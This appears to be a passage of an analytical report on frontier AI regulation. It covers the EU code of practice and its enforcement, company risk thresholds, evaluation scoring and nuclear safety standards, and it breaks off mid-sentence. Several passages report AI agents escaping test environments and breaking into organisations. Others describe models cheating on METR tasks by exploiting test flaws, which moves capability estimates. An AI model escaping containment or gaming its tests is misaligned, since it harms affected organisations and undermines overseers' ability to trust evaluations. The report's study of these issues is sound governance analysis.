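The code prescribes the form of these criteria. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. In a hypothetical scheme for chemical weapons, the lower tier might cover models that save a trained chemist some time, and the upper tier might cover models that can guide a beginner through the whole process.

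The developer then adds a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around its safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

An AI Office official can check whether the tiers exist, whether they are measurable, and whether the company followed its own procedure, but the code does not specify the correct tier. The thresholds companies have chosen so far show that two companies could set their limits at very different levels of danger, and both could follow the code if they justified their choices.

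The code similarly lets each company choose its own measurement protocol for testing, but it sets standards that the tests must meet. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what the developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so the industry's habits partly determine the standard. The results must also be reproducible, meaning that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

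The chapter is much more exact about security. A company must protect its model against threats that include outside attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Cybersecurity specialists have studied such attackers for decades, which may be why the drafters could describe the threat so concretely.

### What the AI Office receives

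Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, describes how the company manages risk across its models. It contains the tiers, the safeguards planned for each, the people responsible, and an estimate of when the company expects a model to exceed the highest tier its models have reached. The company must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

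The company must review the framework at least every twelve months and record any failure to follow it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes.

The second document, the Model Report, covers a particular model and is due by the time that model goes on the market. In it, the company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and which conditions would undermine that judgement. The report must also include all relevant evaluation results, the methods used, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples help the Office interpret the scores, for example by showing whether a model scored zero because it lacked the skill or because it refused to try.

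The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months.

The Office may accept a full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Google took about that long to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the code mainly covers disclosure to the Office. Companies have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so the British lawmakers who complained about Google might still not have received a public summary.

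| Question | Fixed by the Act or the code | Left to someone's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound, and when? | Developers of systemic-risk models; the Act presumes this above 10²⁵ operations | How far the duties reach a model still in testing, which lawyers dispute |
| What must they do? | Write a framework, assess four named risks, report on models and incidents | The developer chooses suitable safeguards |
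| How do testers measure? | With rigorous, reproducible evaluations | The developer chooses the tests |
| What is the limit? | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The developer sets the tiers and the safety margin |
| By what deadline? | 2 to 15 days for incidents; release day for the Model Report | "Reasonable" time for some updates to the report |
| What evidence goes to whom? | Framework, Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office | The developer judges how much the public needs |
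| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | The AI Office; fines under the Act | The Commission decides whether to investigate and what penalty to seek |
| How does the text change? | Yearly review of each company's framework, with dated versions | The AI Office decides when to encourage a review of the code |

Like the Seoul commitments, the code lets companies choose the tests and the limit, the two most important details it leaves open. But a regulator now sees the reasoning behind each choice and has legal powers if it disagrees.

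### Nine months of drafting, and what a signature changes

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, including developers, small businesses, academics and copyright holders, according to Innovation News Network's *EU finalises General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ahead of AI Act rollout*. They started on 30 September 2024 and finished a first draft in mid-November. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported a plan for four drafting rounds, ending in April 2025. After three drafts and a delay, the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began to apply.

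By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

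Meta is still bound by Article 55 even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can use their work under the code to show that they meet the article's duties, while other companies must show this by other adequate means. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have both confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and a task force chaired by the AI Office is meant to help them apply the code consistently.

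Signing the code gives a developer only partial legal protection, and the chapter warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give stronger protection, because a developer that met it would be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covered. Article 55 lets companies rely on the code until such a standard appears, and in September 2026 the Commission was still directing them to the code. Signatories may also be able to use international standards that cover the same topics.

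### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market, enforcement starts a year later, in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff on the eve of enforcement (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

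The Office began by sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office may evaluate a model itself.

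By then the Hugging Face attack had made the requests more urgent. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

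On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which took place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the reports gave her no overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A five-day deadline does not help in such cases, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

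Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

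The Act's text gives the Commission some support, since Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release or use. The code goes further by having signatories manage risk along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code is meant to help companies meet existing obligations without creating or extending any. If a court decided that the Act does not cover test environments, the code could not extend it to them.

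The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

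### Too heavy or too loose

*EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that the code's obligations are extensive and that its instructions for compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already divide responsibility. The code's safety chapter does go far into a company's organisation, suggesting, for instance, that the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. A firm that had sensibly combined these jobs might have to separate them or explain why its arrangement works just as well.

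The code includes ways to reduce the work. Small companies may give less detail, one Model Report may cover several related models, and a company may refer to information it has already sent. If a new model is no more dangerous than one that has been fully assessed, its developer can skip some of the outside testing and updates. A company can also choose not to follow the code and comply another way. The long list of signatories is weaker evidence that the burden is manageable, because many of them do not build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

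Other critics think the code requires too little. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts counted breaches of fundamental rights among the core systemic risks, but the third draft moved them to a category of risks that developers consider only if they find them. The drafters replied that developers know little about many of the uses of general-purpose models, so the companies that build products on the models should be responsible for these risks. This argument is reasonable for a hiring tool built by another company, but less convincing for harms that depend on the model itself, such as the generation of sexual images of children.

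Incident reporting also has gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the EU and Californian rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The code requires companies to track near misses and include relevant patterns in their reports on serious incidents, but an escape that engineers stop in time need not be reported separately. Aviation authorities, by contrast, routinely collect reports of near misses. Virkkunen's complaint about the missing overall picture suggests that a regular count of all incidents would also be useful.

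The best response to the criticism that the code is too loose is that the Office can challenge a company's choices by rejecting a weak justification, testing the model or starting proceedings. How effective this is depends on whether 36 evaluators can keep up with the companies, and whether the Commission is willing to act against American firms while President Trump accuses it of targeting them.

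### How far binding detail has spread

Few other governments have written anything comparable. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as their rules stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or capabilities, and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

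The study is a working paper, and because it leaves out the United States and China, its count does not include California's SB 53. In its sample, three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in strategies and guidance, where imprecise wording has few legal consequences. Many governments had set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies could act on what they found. Where reporting duties existed, they usually came from older rules for other sectors and applied to companies that use AI, such as banks or online platforms, which may know little about how the underlying model behaves.

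The European rules could still affect practice elsewhere without new laws. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some expect a developer to sell the same model everywhere but send the full documentation only to Europe, since a second set of documents costs little. Others point out that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself. Building a separate, less protected version for each market would be expensive, so signatories may follow the code worldwide.

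## Risk thresholds set by AI companies

Some companies wrote limits for their own models before the European code required them to define risk tiers. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, eight months before developers in Seoul promised to set thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a policy. By then, twenty had agreed to write one.

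The company that a limit binds also writes it. It usually runs the tests too, and decides whether its model has crossed the line.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's main policy on severe risks. Its second version, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three areas of capability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High", one level below "Critical".

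OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes a model at the Critical level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-protected systems, without a human directing each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

A security expert could use this description to recognise an extreme case, but in a borderline case, two experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many", how well protected those systems must be, and how much human guidance is too much.

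On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, citing a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It then ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra met the threshold. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acted on the possibility that the model had reached the threshold before confirming it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the early evidence, together with the Hugging Face attack, had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

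The decision stays within the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers.

A model designated Critical needs stronger safeguards but can still be released. OpenAI released Astra with added protections and later held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In both cases, OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

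While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, overlaps with the first and is meant to satisfy both Californian law and the European code. OpenAI did not assign this second framework's risk tiers in its releases up to mid-September.

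### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, includes a numerical threshold for models that automate research, especially AI research. Such models could speed up AI development so much that other dangers would arrive very quickly.

Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

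Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity is a different and much easier target. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The ratings came from informal polls and interviews, but benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at an estimated 1.9 times their rate before October 2025.

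The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below it. The baseline may also differ from the one in the policy, because METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's own earlier pace, while the policy requires a comparison with progress made with little help from AI. METR did conclude that AI caused most of the acceleration, which is relevant to the second half of the test.

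METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

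Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated the day before the filing. In that report, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, but they leave an outsider unsure whether the threshold applies to a model or to the company as a whole.

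Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that also approves the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

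Crossing the threshold has one fairly precise consequence, which concerns the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the report covers models past the threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days.

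Most other measures are plans. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft. It also recommends that every developer at this level be able to protect its models against very well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to do so itself if its rivals do not.

The policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons clearly specify who would receive a model's help, but are vague about how much help is too much. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one covers models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, letting a well-funded team develop a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether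 a model has crossed a threshold.

### A pledge that its author could change

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if it was far enough below the existing thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the 2024 edition as maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

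A comprehensive rewrite of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy requires a delay in only two scenarios, both involving models past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

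Neither scenario covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, which Anthropic left out deliberately. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

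Every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them stops. Anthropic's preferred solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. That answers the objection only once such a body exists and covers all the relevant companies.

After the rewrite, Anthropic clarified in April that it might also pause in circumstances other than the two scenarios. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic may therefore do more than its policy requires,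 but outside the two scenarios, resuming early would not breach the policy.

The policy had been losing operational detail since 2024. The first edition had specified that testers should use 1% of computation to draw out a model's abilities, and had set a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements because particular methods became outdated and the science was too immature to justify an exact buffer. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because it had found that the shorter one left too little time for thorough tests. In 2026 it stopped specifying lists of controls for future models, having come to find such lists "overly rigid".

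These reasons are respectable and match the general case against writing rules too early. But outsiders now have less to check. An auditor could previously check whether Anthropic kept the sixfold buffer, but now has to judge the quality of an argument.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and changed its definition of the automated research threshold in two of them. The July version clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. Readers who compare the two reports therefore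 have to take into account that these thresholds differ.

Readers can at least see that the scale changed. Anthropic requires board approval for each revision, publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect, and records the differences. This makes the process for changing the text, the subject of the eighth question, clearer than in most of the texts in earlier sections, but Anthropic still controls that process.

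### How a scoring rule can decide compliance

A fixed limit would also need a fixed way of measuring. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person.

In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it.

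If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, a figure of 11.3 hours would be less than half the limit, and OpenAI could proceed. A figure of 71 hours would be almost three times the limit, and 270 hours would be more than eleven times. A different limit would not necessarily help, because any limit between 11.3 and 270 hours would lead to the same dispute over whether the model exceeds it.

A simplified example shows why the effect is so large. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 24 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and the time horizon is below 24 hours. If the tester discards the three runs with suspected cheating, the rate is 4 out of 7, or 57%, and the model is over the limit. Counting cheating as success gives 70%.

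A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting a pass would credit it with an ability it may lack. But it may have been able to do the task and found a quicker way, so counting a fail could understate its ability. Finding the flaw it exploited may also take skill that matters for safety. For a limit meant to prevent disasters, the cautious choice is to count cheating as success, or at least to require a further test when the result depends on how cheating is counted. A developer that picks the scoring method after seeing the results has a reason to prefer the one that gives the lowest figure.

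A measurement protocol would have to fix the scoring method beforehand. It would also have to define cheating and assign someone to check each run for it, because reclassifying a handful of runs could move a model across the limit.

OpenAI has suggested using a different measure, perplexity, alongside other evaluations to set limits that would apply to all developers. In late 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

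Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5. The measure takes little compute and yields a single number, but that number depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into units.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would make perplexity a common unit, but companies would still need a common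 test text and an independent tester before a rule could use it.

### Company frameworks and international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Oxford, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with existing risk management standards. These include ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and a standard for medical devices.

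| | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Named frontier risks | A method for finding risks, including new ones |
| Limits | Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | Reasons for each limit, tied to severity and likelihood |
| Responsibility | Named officers or groups, in varying arrangements | Top management accountable, with separate oversight |
| Outside involvement | Sometimes third-party tests | Consultation; third-party tests rarely feature |
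| Revision | Fast, at the company's discretion | Slow, by consensus; every five years for ISO |

The most important difference is that companies' limits are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. That is only part of risk, which the standards define as a combination of how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Suppose a company labels one model "high" for hacking and another "high" for biology. Unless it connects both labels to severity and likelihood, nobody can tell whether the two models are equally dangerous or need equally strong protection. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies justify their thresholds and make the levels comparable across risks.

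They also found that most frameworks either don't mention resources or are ambiguous about them. In Seoul, the companies had promised to assign "sufficient resources" to safety, according to the text in AGORA's database. A framework could name a responsible officer and appear complete without giving that person any staff or budget.

The standards would not fill every gap. Many are abstract and predate general-purpose AI. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly provide for reporting serious incidents, although some company frameworks do. Requiring developers only to follow ISO 31000 would therefore give them a sound procedure for managing risk but no indication of which AI capabilities should concern them.

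Ziosi and colleagues compared texts from 2025, and Anthropic's policy has since moved closer to the standards in some respects. Its Risk Reports must now assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Ziosi and colleagues had called for more on both points. Anthropic added these requirements in the same rewrite that dropped its stricter pause pledge, so a framework can improve as a management system while its limits loosen.

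### One US accord under two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment on frontier AI. Brockman signed for OpenAI. Some reports call the text the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and others the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The two names almost certainly refer to the same document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* uses the first name, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the second as the title on the signed text. Both articles describe the same signatories, the same four layers of control and the same remark that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,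 2026), an October commentary written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is also about this September text.

In the first layer, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It must pay attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers.

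The accord is quite specific about who inside a company should do what. It is also clearer than the Seoul commitments about outside checking, which they had left optional. But it sets no capability threshold, no test method and no deadline for the first audit. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them or send them to a government.

The auditor also checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A weak monitoring system could therefore pass the audit if it works as designed. Similarly, the outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year under its policy covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

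The accord's clause on hacking comes closest to setting an outcome that outsiders could check, because the victim of an intrusion may notice it. Three signatories had disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond their test environments. A repeat would count as a failure under the accord but carries no penalty.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks other questions about frontier AI remain unanswered. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they could still add thresholds and test methods.

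### How a voluntary standard can gain legal weight

A promise can matter in court even if breaking it carries no penalty. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, someone who is harmed can sue for negligence. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm.

"Reasonable care" is a principle, so a judge or jury has to decide what it required in each case. Industry practice is an obvious guide. If a developer never hired an outside auditor and its model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could point out that six leading companies had publicly called such audits "critical to ensuring a safe future". The developer would then have to explain why it had thought them unnecessary.

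A company's own framework can similarly serve as evidence. If the company promised to monitor a model and did not, the promise suggests that it knew about the danger and had a precaution available. Courts generally treat such documents as evidence of how much care was required, but they do not treat every departure from them as negligence.

Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In a much-cited American case from 1932, tugs including the *T. J. Hooper* lost two barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, AI developers could not protect themselves merely by agreeing on a weak standard.

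However, negligence law works slowly and usually applies after the harm has occurred. The victim must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm, which may be hard when the evidence is in the developer's logs. A large disaster could also cost more than any company can pay.

Like SB 53, the risk of negligence claims may discourage companies from making precise promises. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", which would probably make them less useful to a claimant. A standard shared by all the leading developers would reduce this problem, because no company would take on extra legal risk by being more specific than its rivals.

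## Nuclear power safety

Nuclear power has the kind of shared safety standards that frontier AI still lacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes them under its 1957 founding treaty, the Statute, which authorises it to "establish or adopt" them. The Statute contains no radiation limit or design rule. The agency and its member states added that detail over the following decades, mostly in documents that a state may adopt or ignore. The standards bind the agency itself, but bind states only in projects it assists. The agency's safeguards inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, work under separate agreements.

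### The first codes and guides

IAEA (2011) describes 1958 to 1973 as a bottom-up period, when the agency collected existing safety practices and identified what it needed to require. When governments wanted advice on power reactors, it often judged each project case by case. Servant and Iansiti, in *The IAEA Plans for Establishing Safety Codes and Guides*, explain that this took longer and gave less consistent results than written criteria would have. More countries were also starting nuclear programmes, and some were still setting up their regulatory procedures.

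In October 1974 a group of twelve senior experts first met to supervise the drafting of nuclear safety criteria. The criteria covered five subjects: government organisation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance. Two or three experts and agency staff drafted each document from national rules and practices that the agency had collected. Specialist committees, the senior group and member states then reviewed it. The agency was largely reconciling existing national rules. Drafters of an international AI standard have much less to work from, since few governments have binding rules for frontier models.

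The IAEA's *An Overview of the Nuclear Safety Standards (NUSS) Programme*, published in 1979, lists five codes and 45 safety guides, some still in preparation. The codes set minimum requirements, and the guides recommended ways to meet them. Two guides dealt with floods, one at river sites and one at coastal sites.

### From a principle to a sea wall

The standards now have three levels. Safety Fundamentals state the overall objective and principles. Safety Requirements use "shall" to state what must happen. Safety Guides use "should" to recommend how to meet the requirements, although a user may take equivalent measures instead.

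Flooding is a good example to follow through the levels. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a flood that disables the power supply and the cooling pumps can cause the core to melt.

Ten principles sit at the top of the IAEA's safety standards, according to its *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*. One calls for all practical efforts to prevent accidents and limit their effects. This principle applies to floods, although it doesn't mention them.

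The requirements are more specific. The flood hazard at each site must be evaluated, and designers must protect the plant against it with an adequate margin. They must also avoid "cliff edge effects", in which a slightly worse event has a far worse result. A plant has a cliff edge if, for example, water a few centimetres above a wall would flood every backup generator. Equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large or early release of radioactivity must have a margin even against floods higher than the one in the design.

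The IAEA's guide on floods, *Meteorological and Hydrological Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations* (2011), explains how engineers can find a flood height in metres, which nothing described so far gives them. Under its initial screening rule for tsunamis, a site with no evidence of past tsunamis needs no further study if it is more than 10 km from the sea or more than 50 m above the mean water level. For other coastal sites, analysts gather records of past waves, identify earthquakes and landslides that could cause new ones, and simulate how the water would reach the plant. They also calculate the lowest water level, because a retreating sea can leave the cooling intake dry.

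The result helps set the design basis flood, the flood that the plant must withstand. The guide's preferred solution is to put everything important to safety above the level of this flood, and the alternative is a permanent barrier such as a sea wall. A companion guide, the IAEA's *Design of Nuclear Installations Against External Events Excluding Earthquakes*, covers the loads on structures and the criteria for accepting a design. The agency standardises the measurement protocol, but each site gets its own limit, which the national regulator must accept or reject.

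At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the operator had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. The operator's own trial calculation in 2008 had produced a wave of more than 15 metres, but the operator had not strengthened the plant's defences in response. Coastal floods had been on the IAEA's list of guides for 32 years, but nobody had made the operator act on the 2008 calculation, so vague guidance was not the main problem.

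The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could compel the operators it licenses to respond. A year after the accident, it used its licensing powers to make them re-evaluate the flood hazards at each site, according to its *Guidance for Performing a Tsunami, Surge, or Seiche Hazard Assessment*. If the re-evaluated hazard exceeded a plant's design basis, the operator had to assess how it would affect the plant.

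The IAEA was slower to update its standards. Its flood guide was already in print when the tsunami struck, according to IAEA (2023), so the agency added a note saying that a later edition would include the lessons. It updated its requirements for design in 2016 and for sites in 2019. But the replacement guide, *Meteorological, Hydrological and Other Natural Hazards in Site Evaluation for Nuclear Installations* (2025), was still a draft awaiting governments' comments in July 2025, more than fourteen years after the accident. The draft adds advice on floods beyond the design basis and on other hazards, including wildfire and space weather.

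### A target for core damage

Reactor safety also has a numerical target. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), a report by its advisory group INSAG, gives existing plants a target of less than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. Future plants could aim for one per 100,000 years. The report adds that emergency measures could make a large radioactive release outside the plant at least ten times less likely than core damage.

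A frequency of one in 10,000 sounds remote for a single reactor. For a fleet of 400, the expected number of core damage accidents is:

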